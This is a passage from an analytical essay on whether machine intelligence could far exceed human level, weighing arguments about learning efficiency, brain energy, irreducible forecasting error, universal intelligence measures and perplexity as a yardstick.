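Chollet is right that this ratio has a maximum. Suppose that a hidden rule is one of about a million equally likely candidates, and that a learner can ask yes-or-no questions about it. Each answer can at best halve the list, so no learner can be sure of finding the rule with fewer than 20 answers. A perfect learner would need only five fewer answers than people if people need 25, but would be a hundred times as efficient if they need 2,000. Chollet's claim that we are near the maximum depends on where people fall between cases like these.

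Towell accepts that people come close to the bound, and cites their scores on Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few examples of how a pattern of coloured squares changes, and the solver has to work out the rule. Towell puts people at about 85% and AI systems well below. But in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the original version of the test, although it had trained on the public puzzles and used an enormous amount of computing, and people were probably still more efficient learners. Even so, the comparison only ranks people against machines, and people could be better than machines but still far from the bound.

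The puzzles also favour people because they involve objects, counting and simple shapes, which we know a great deal about from evolution and childhood. Under Chollet's formula, this knowledge belongs in the denominator and so lowers our score, but nobody knows how to measure it. Comparing people with the theoretical optimum is no easier. Towell identifies that optimum with Solomonoff induction, which considers every explanation a computer could express and gives more weight to the simpler ones, but no computer can carry it out in full.

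Towell's first objection rests on the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well, so a method can be optimal only for a particular range of problems. He concludes that Chollet's ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested. This goes further than the theorem allows, because most of the problems in that average have no pattern at all. A method could be good at every problem with a discoverable pattern and lose only on the rest. Our learning may still be badly suited to some problems that matter, but the theorem can't establish whether it is.

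Towell's other main objection concerns working memory. Chollet had argued that notebooks and databases give people most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory, but Towell replies that these tools don't let anyone consider 500 variables together. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how its many parts act on one another, and before AlphaFold people had failed for decades to predict it reliably, even with supercomputers.

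An answer can depend on every part of a problem without a mind having to hold all the parts at once. For example, suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. If the switches are set at random, someone who sees only 499 of them learns nothing about whether the lamp is on. But a child can walk along the whole row and work out the answer while remembering only "odd" or "even". Discovering the rule would be much harder, and a larger working memory might help with that. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that people had determined in laboratories, so it isn't a clear case of more efficient learning. Its results show how much a system can do with a great deal of data and computing, however efficiently it learns.

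Chollet's claim is about how efficiently people learn from experience, so people might be close to the best possible efficiency and still be far below the best possible performance. No engine can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into work, but a ship's engine is far more powerful than a motorcycle's because it burns more fuel. Similarly, a machine that learned exactly as efficiently as a person, but from a million times as much experience, would know more and be able to do far more.

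### The brain's energy and size

Cannell's argument is about a different ratio, computing per unit of energy. In *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know*, published on the forum LessWrong in January 2022, he estimated that the brain uses about 10 watts, below the usual figure of 20, and performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> simple multiply-and-add operations a second. That works out to between 10<sup>−14</sup> and 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation.

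The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. At body temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and the brain seems to use at least three million times as much. Cannell argued that most of this gap is unavoidable. A device that works near Landauer's minimum makes constant errors, and reliable ones need many times more energy. A single multiplication takes many elementary steps. Cannell also thought that moving a bit along a wire takes a minimum amount of energy that rises with distance. He concluded that no conventional machine with the brain's size and power could do much better than the brain.

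In 2023, critics disputed Cannell's claim that the brain is near a physical limit. Yudkowsky pointed out that a single signal between two neurons releases thousands of molecules that the cells must collect again, and moves thousands of ions across the membrane that must be pumped back. He found it hard to believe that such a process could be within a factor of a thousand of the best possible. Cannell answered that a signal needs many particles to be precise, just as a poll needs many respondents. The physicist Steven Byrnes argued that Cannell's minimum energy for wires describes the thin wires on today's chips and is not a law of physics, since well-designed cables can carry signals over long distances with much smaller losses. Byrnes's objection is more damaging, because communication accounts for a large part of Cannell's energy budget. The brain is very energy-efficient, but Cannell did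 not establish that it is near a physical limit.

Even if he was right, the limit applies only to machines that use as little power as a brain. A machine that used a million times the brain's 10 watts would draw 10 megawatts, a small fraction of what a large data centre draws. Even if its hardware were a thousand times less efficient than the brain, it would do a thousand times as much computing. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $1,000 an hour. Our ancestors could never have found enough food to power such a brain. The machine would have to be large to shed its heat, but its signals would be fast enough to cover the longer distances.

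Cannell could accept all of this. He expected machine minds to use perhaps a kilowatt each, a hundred times as much power as the brain, and he left the quality of the brain's software out of his analysis. His conclusion was mainly about how quickly AI could improve once it matched us. If brains are already efficient, engineers would have fewer easy hardware gains left to make.

### Specialised or general

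In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that our own generality is "simply an illusion". As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximate Turing machines (idealised universal computers), which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

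They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people "suck" at it because they can't explore enough possible moves or remember the ones they have explored. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the jumbo jet. Both can be right, since people may be able to take up almost any activity and still do many of them badly.

LeCun and his co-authors developed his side two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made us good at what our survival required and that we can't see our own blind spots. They say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because a program that easily beats him is not hard to write. In place of AGI, they propose "Superhuman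 Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

Sceptics of AGI often quote LeCun, but his premise implies more room above human level. If our abilities fit the life of a hunter-gatherer, there is no reason to expect us to be near the best possible performance at designing drugs or proving theorems. Goldfeder and colleagues think specialised AI could be most valuable in tasks like these, where human thinking is weak and correct answers now matter. They say their definition of intelligence is close to Chollet's, but they don't share his view that people are near the optimum.

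They answer Hassabis that we can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions, meaning rules that turn inputs into outputs. This is true, but it proves less than the chess example does, because it shows only that every mind is limited, not that a machine could do much better than we do. A typical rule with 60 yes-or-no inputs has no description much shorter than a table of all its answers. That table would have about 10<sup>18</sup> entries, probably more than a brain can store. With 300 inputs, it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store it either.

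The paper argues that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on one job, so it doesn't predict a single mind that is better at everything. Its "key insight" is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to be superhuman in some fields and worse than people in others. On this view, there is room above human intelligence, but different systems would occupy different parts of it.

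Deutsch could accept the chess example too. LeCun attributes our weakness at chess to the speed and memory needed to search through moves, and Deutsch has always agreed that machines can surpass us in both. Those advantages alone leave the best human player with almost no chance of winning a game against a machine.

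## The view that the world limits what extra intelligence can achieve

People who hold the third view think that, beyond some point, better thinking changes outcomes very little, because so much depends on chance, missing information and the pace of experiments and institutions. They think extra ability helps less in most of life than in chess, where nothing on the board is hidden or random, the rules never change, and the player who sees further ahead nearly always wins.

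Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, gave an early version of this view in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He spent most of the essay disputing that intelligence is a single scale, but he also criticised what he called "thinkism", the belief that enough thought can solve any problem. He argued that no mind could discover how the body ages just by reading all the existing papers, because they don't contain the answer. Somebody has to run experiments, which take time. This is a sound objection to an AI that only reads, but it leaves open how much a better mind could gain by choosing better experiments.

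In 2026 the economist Noah Smith returned to the question in his newsletter Noahpinion. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, yet employment and daily life had hardly changed. Smith considered whether regulation and other bottlenecks may be delaying the benefits, or whether intelligence itself may bring diminishing returns. The lack of economic change is consistent with both explanations, and also with the fact that new technologies usually take years to spread.

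### People near the irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most specific case for this view in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They focus less on intelligence than on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and they think people gained their power mainly through tools. So they compare AI with trained people who have good tools, not with an unaided brain.

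They argue that AI can leave people far behind, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they think, there is a high irreducible error, the part of a prediction error that no predictor could remove with the information available. If trained people already make few errors beyond those, a better mind has little left to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions, which they repeated that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*:

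- AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They expect this to hold particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools.
- The same is true of "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The second prediction is narrow enough that an AI that was brilliant at talking people into taking their medicine would not refute it. It also doesn't imply that AI persuasion is harmless, since a million copies of a merely competent fraudster could do enormous damage. Neither prediction includes a threshold for what counts as a meaningful lead.

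Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the guide that political forecasting needs much less calculation than chess, where a program gains by examining millions of positions that no person has time to consider. Better data and training can improve a forecast a great deal, but once a skilled team has both, Narayanan and Kapoor expect simple tools to extract nearly all the predictive information in the data.

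### A coin with a known bias

A biased coin shows how forecasting accuracy can reach a limit that more intelligence cannot raise. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, everyone knows this, and no flip affects the next. A person who guesses at random is right half the time. A person who calls heads on six flips out of ten, to match the bias, is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A person who always calls heads is right 60% of the time. A child could learn this method, and no forecaster who knows only the bias can beat it, however intelligent.

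Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of yes-or-no calls. The Brier score, a common way of marking them, counts heads as 1 and tails as 0 and squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If the true chance of heads is p and the forecast is q, the average score over many flips is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Skill can reduce only the first term. The second is the irreducible error, which is 0.24 for this coin, so even a perfect forecast scores 0.24. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 58% scores 0.2404, so moving from 50% to 58% removes 96% of the reducible error.

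Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that trained people's forecasts of elections and wars already contain almost no avoidable error. This is much harder to check for an election than for a coin, because each election happens once and nobody knows the true probability. If a candidate wins after a forecast of 60%, the forecaster may have judged the chances perfectly or may have missed evidence that made the win nearly certain. Researchers can average scores over many events, but an average doesn't show how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

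### Engineers and chief executives

Chance events have more time to disrupt long-term plans. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence therefore helps less with strategy than with short-term work. They use "short-term work" to mean products that someone can judge on their own merits, such as a computer program or a bridge design. Long-term work includes setting a company's direction for the next decade, which nobody can assess with confidence until the company has tried it.

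People who hold this view argue that unpredictable events accumulate. A rival changes its prices, a minister resigns, and each surprise alters the conditions under which the next one happens. Over a short period, a sophisticated forecast can be much more accurate than a simple one, as with the weather. But its errors grow over longer periods, until it does no better than a rule of thumb such as "expect the average". Greater ability postpones that point, but often not by much. In a system where small errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend useful forecasts by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand.

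Extra skill also makes little difference on very easy questions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, advises concentrating on the "Goldilocks zone" between questions that a simple rule can answer and questions that nobody can. Barak and Edelman quote this advice and expect AI's advantage to be greatest in that zone.

To test the idea, they imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They doubt that the second would have much advantage, because the first can use AI wherever fast information processing helps. In chess, a vast tree of moves and replies can justify a program's queen sacrifice, but in business, an event missing from such a tree would soon make most of it useless.

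Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests. On average, male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If this kind of ability were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, who are about three standard deviations above the mean.

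The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. Medical schools select students by examination and voters don't choose mayors that way, so the averages partly reflect how people get these jobs rather than what would help them do the work. The figures for company heads are even evidence against the conclusion. Their average score rises from 0.4 standard deviations in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest firms, even though the heads of large firms coordinate more people and probably plan further ahead.

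Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. A brilliant physicist usually can't direct a government, but a president can because millions of people accept the office as legitimate. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone. A commenter replied that one AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and run thousands of copies working towards the same goals. Such a system would still have to win people's trust or find ways to do without it, but its copies would already give it a large organisation.

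The line between short-term and long-term work is also less clear than the two-firm example suggests. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that research can take decades of planning. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. An AI that could do this kind of research would be good at some long-term planning. But mathematics has little of the noise involved in running a company, so success there would not show that the same system could do a chief executive's job.

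### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's version of the third view comes from economics. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so economists would say that its marginal return to pilots is low. In 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He listed five things that could hold back a very intelligent system:

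- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even an extremely powerful AI could predict some chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
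- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow things down. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** The speed of light is one limit, and Landauer's minimum energy for erasing information is another.

These factors matter less if a mind thinks better than we do, not just faster. Suppose a medical project takes one year of thinking and nine years of experiments, run one after another. A mind that did all the thinking instantly would shorten the project from ten years to nine. A mind that thought no faster than we do, but chose its experiments so well that it needed only a third of them, would finish in four years.

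Amodei expects gains of this second kind in biology. He estimates that major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. He notes that a small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

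The CRISPR example is good evidence that scientists can miss a useful idea for decades. But such ideas are easier to see in hindsight, and more ordinary experts might have found this one sooner. The example is therefore a reason to expect a lot from a "country of geniuses", but weaker evidence about minds far above genius. Amodei thinks AI will keep getting smarter quickly, but that other factors will eventually limit its effect. He doesn't claim that extra intelligence has already stopped helping.

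### Small advantages over many decisions

Even near a limit, a small advantage can become decisive when someone uses it often enough. Suppose a person repeatedly bets £1 at even odds and wins 51% of the time. Their chance of being ahead is about 54% after 100 bets and about 98% after 10,000. An observer who watched only a few dozen bets would probably conclude that skill made no difference.

Improvements can also build on one another. Smith describes how Chinese refiners of rare earths, metals that are difficult to separate, spent four decades collecting small tricks that made their process cheaper. He thinks AI could monitor a factory through sensors, suggest many small changes and keep the ones that work. A process that improved by 1% a week would be 68% better after a year, although no single change would look impressive. Smith says this advantage would come from a computer's ability to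 handle huge amounts of data quickly and would not require a higher kind of intelligence.

Repetition helps only if the decision-maker has an advantage in each decision. Two people who both know the coin's bias will do equally well on average, however many flips they predict. The decisions must also be fairly independent, and each possible loss must be small enough to survive. An investor can make thousands of trades, but a government can rarely fight the same war again. Copies of a single AI system would not decide independently if they had the same blind spots, and they could all lose their bets at once.

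### Changing the situation

An able agent can refuse or change the task it is given. A person who can't predict a coin flip can refuse the bet, bet on something that rewards study, or control the flip. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues worked with a machine that tossed a coin so consistently that it landed the same way up every time. Similarly, farmers who could not forecast a drought a year ahead built reservoirs, which made the forecast matter less.

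Tetlock's advice about the Goldilocks zone therefore supports both sides of the argument, since it implies that effort is wasted on unpredictable questions but also that a good strategist will look for questions where effort helps. Another reader told Barak and Edelman that an AI would need only one strategy that was beyond human reach and gave it a significant advantage. Such strategies may exist in what this debate calls a rich domain, a field of action too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies or rule out unexpected ones.

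Amodei expects intelligence to "route around" many of the obstacles on his list over time. An AI might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve clinical trials. Physical laws would remain, and the other obstacles might never disappear completely. A new accelerator, for example, would still take years to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor give this possibility less weight. They say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that these limits *should* lie outside it, which makes their view partly a recommendation. A rule that only a doctor may approve a treatment will restrain an AI as long as people enforce it, but people can repeal it if the AI's advice seems good enough. How long such limits last therefore depends on political choices as well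 as the AI's ability.

### Limits of the methods tried so far

A task may also seem to have a ceiling because nobody has found a better way to do it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027 about very rapid AI progress, argues this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It agrees that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It suggests that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible political forecasters. Later observers would have said the same of the exceptional amateurs whom Tetlock called superforecasters, and then of teams of them, but each time a new method did better.

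This history shows that people have been wrong about where the limit was, but not that the limit is still far away, because we would also see ever smaller improvements as forecasters approached it. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room may be small.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the irreducible error can fall. Better polling lowers it, and so might training methods that AI helps to discover. They expect people to benefit from these advances as well. But a person who may copy an AI's forecast can never fall far behind it, so their prediction can be tested only if "simple automated tools" excludes the AI that people are competing against. Chess gives some reason for caution about the prediction. Teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams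 seems to have taken place since Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and the jump in playing strength that followed, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything.

The coin, too, was unpredictable only to someone who knew nothing except its bias. A camera that measured its speed and spin as it left the hand could make the same flip much easier to predict. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) draws the general distinction between error caused by lack of knowledge and error caused by true randomness. Better measurements and methods can reduce the first kind, which, according to the paper, includes some of the error that people call irreducible.

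Smith gives language as an example of a problem that one method failed to solve and another solved. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer use language as people do, with little success. Language models then learned to do it from enormous amounts of text, although nobody can write down the rules they follow. Smith suspects that economies, plasmas and turbulent air may have similar "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp but not too chaotic for a machine to use. We can't infer from one success how many such laws there are. We knew that language had patterns a machine could learn because people were already fluent, but we have no similar assurance about elections.

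Political forecasting may soon test Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction directly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI forecasters are close to the accuracy of the best people and improving rapidly. Within a year or two, they should either level off near that accuracy or far exceed it, which would refute the prediction. Levelling off would support it, but only for forecasts based on the kinds of news and polls that people and machines now share, because a new source of data could lower the irreducible error for both.

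## Whether distance above human level can be measured

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, so we will be able to see whether AI becomes much better than the best people at predicting elections. Intelligence as a whole has no agreed score. Without one, two people who expect exactly the same machines may disagree about whether those machines will be far beyond humans or only a little beyond them.

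### Every computable task at once

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that would apply to any possible mind. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a job. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

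- Υ ("upsilon") is the score, and π ("pi") is the agent that receives it.
- Σ ("sigma") means "add up". The small μ ∈ E ("mu in E") means that we add up over every environment μ in E, the set of all environments a computer could simulate.
- K(μ) ("K of mu") is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The weight, two to the power of minus K, halves with every extra bit.
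- V<sub>μ</sub>(π) ("V of pi in mu") is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The score is the agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with most of the weight on the simple ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It chooses each action as follows:

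1. It uses Solomonoff induction, Towell's ideal of learning, to weigh every program that could have produced what it has observed so far. The weight halves with every extra bit of length.
2. For each plan it could follow, it works out the reward under every program and takes the weighted average.
3. It takes the first step of the best plan, observes what happens and starts again.

No computer can do this, however fast it is. There are infinitely many programs to check, and some of them run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of those. Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, because it considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. But the work doubles with each extra bit of length allowed, so allowing programs of up to 1,000 bits would multiply it by about 10<sup>301</sup>.

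Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat this "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum that runs through AGI and superintelligence. AIXI gives "the best possible agent" a clear meaning under one definition, but it doesn't show how far below that agent we are. Nobody can calculate a person's score, because no program can compute K in general and nobody can test a person in infinitely many environments. AIXI is also assumed to have unlimited computing power, so some of its lead over us would be out of reach of any physical machine.

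AIXI can't be computed, but that doesn't prove that real machines must score much lower. For any margin, however small, some finite program scores within that margin of AIXI. We have no practical way to find that program, though, and it might be too large to build.

The score also depends on the programming language we use to measure program length. If a new language shortens an environment's description by 10 bits, that environment's weight rises about a thousandfold. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that any computable agent, even an unintelligent one, scores almost as well as possible under some language. They also described a language under which AIXI would never depart from a fixed routine, because it would expect endless punishment if it did. These languages are contrived, but the theory has no rule for choosing a natural one.

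A more practical objection is that most computable environments have nothing to do with people. A game that rewards the agent for pressing a button on every prime-numbered turn takes very few bits to describe, so it gets far more weight in the sum than a hospital does. AIXI could plausibly learn medicine too, because an agent needs to be an excellent learner to do well in so many environments. But a real machine has limited resources and may have to give up some abilities to gain others. We could restrict the sum to environments that people care about, but somebody would then have to choose the environments and their weights.

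### One change on several scales

Even where everyone agrees on the task, the size of a lead depends on how we express it. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the players' results. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score ten times as many game points as their opponent, counting a draw as half a point each. The best human players are rated at about 2800. The table compares four ratings with that level.

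| Rating | Rise in rating | Odds against a 2800 player | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 | none | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3200 | 14% | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 3600 | 29% | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 4000 | 43% | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Going from 2800 to 3600 is a 29% rise in rating and a hundredfold rise in odds. The 29% is arbitrary, because only differences between ratings matter. If chess officials added 10,000 points to everybody's rating, no prediction would change, but the same improvement would be a rise of 6%. A player rated 3600 already takes 99% of the points, as the last column shows, so by that measure it has almost no room left to improve. The odds have no upper limit, but this doesn't show that chess has unlimited room for improvement, because the formula can be applied to a rating of 10,000 whether or not anything could play that well.

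Ord also points out that runaway improvement can send one measure to infinity while another only reaches 100%. Suppose an AI succeeds at 90% of its tasks, and each new version fails half as often as the last. The success rate rises from 90% to 95%, 97.5% and then 98.75%, while the number of successes per failure rises from 9 to 19, 39 and then 79. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the infinite series of improvements takes two years in total. By then the number of successes per failure has become infinite, but the success rate has only risen to 100%.

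Ord also notes that recent models of AI improving itself often measure computational efficiency, or how much work a system gets from each unit of computing, to avoid the "extremely thorny" problem of measuring intelligence. He says these are models of a "labour explosion", because the amount of work of a given quality grows. A steep curve in such a model therefore doesn't measure growth in intelligence.

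Evenly spaced numbers needn't mean evenly spaced abilities. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* ("y" is a graph's vertical axis) gives the example of three people whose chances of beating you on a mathematics test are 50%, 73% and 88%. The odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 each time, but that doesn't mean each person has one more unit of mathematical ability than the last. Likewise, the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the test's designers chose the spacing.

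Changing the units can make a lead look large or small, though it can't change who comes first. We can avoid this problem by tying the measure to something that matters for its own sake. If an aircraft landing system's success rate improves from 99% to 99.9%, the gain is less than one percentage point, but crashes fall to a tenth of what they were. For most purposes we should count the crashes, but intelligence in general has no such natural unit.

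### Minds that do not line up

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the problem is more basic than units. They reject what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has a place on a single line from less intelligent to more. They point out that talk of an intelligence explosion often depends on this model, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can plot it on one axis.

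Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists in some sense, as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and they see no way to weight them that isn't arbitrary. For any formula that rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, they say, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result. Suppose one system scores 90 out of 100 at mathematics and 30 at dealing with people, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the second system has the higher average, 65 to 60. If mathematics counts double, the first system does, 70 to about 63.

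They distinguish familiar intelligence, which has roughly the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, from "strange intelligence", which doesn't. A strange intelligence is uneven from field to field, and even within one field it may combine insights no person would have with mistakes hardly any person would make. They expect AI to be like this, so they think neither a blunder, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", nor a single brilliant result is enough to judge how able a whole system is. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, for example, but those tests were only ever a guide to wider ability in humans.

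Someone who expects a lot of room above us can accept nearly all of this. No agreed score places humans above chimpanzees, and humans don't outperform them at everything. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was better than university students at remembering the positions of numerals shown on a screen for a fifth of a second. Later work found that people could match him with enough practice. Yet the survival of wild chimpanzees depends on what people decide to do with forests, while our survival doesn't depend on chimpanzees. A machine could have a similar lead over us even if nobody could measure it.

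The reply is good and doesn't contradict Chilson and Schwitzgebel. A system that was better than people at every task would score higher under any set of weights, and one that was better at most of the tasks that determine who controls what might not need to be better at the rest. But the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help us measure how large a lead is, or detect one before its effects are obvious. It changes the question from how high a machine is on a scale to which tasks it does better than we do, and how much depends on those tasks.

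### Perplexity as a practical yardstick

Among today's language models, abilities tend to improve together. The better a model predicts text, the higher its average score on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and the relationship is close to linear. A single number can therefore be useful for comparing these models. But they all learned from human writing in similar ways, so the pattern might not hold for a different kind of mind, just as IQ tests don't work outside our species.

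Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026). He wants AI companies to share perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a basis for safety standards. He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data, and that developers' many other techniques mostly harness that intelligence.

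At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The model's loss on the whole text is the average of these losses, and its perplexity is e, about 2.718, raised to the power of that average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

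OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns below follow from these figures if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
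|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

A change from 37% to 47% per token looks small for the distance between an early chatbot and a machine that solves famous open problems. But the differences multiply, and over a passage of 100 tokens the better model gives the correct passage a probability about ten billion times higher. Neither number measures how much more intelligent the model is. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". We can measure the loss precisely, but we have to observe which capabilities appear at each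 level.

The loss has also been falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The lines meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but would take less than one at the new rate.

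This change may not last. An online commenter, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the line is steep because the company was catching up, and it would flatten once the backlog was gone. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it released around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. A handful of models from less than a year is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

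The measurements may also be misleading. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Ord worried that the graph's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Another suspicion was that newer models do better on this test only because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested a similar idea with 19 models that anyone can download. He measured their perplexity on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, and found that the choice of text made little difference to how well perplexity predicted their ability. This supports using code as a test, but it can't rule out a fault in OpenAI's data.

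Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that models from different families are harder to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25, so the second looks worse. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead.

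### What a text-prediction score leaves out

Perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can add a great deal of ability without lowering the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3, with roughly the same loss, scores 149. In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models went from writing short programs to working on their own for hours, but their loss barely changed, so perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

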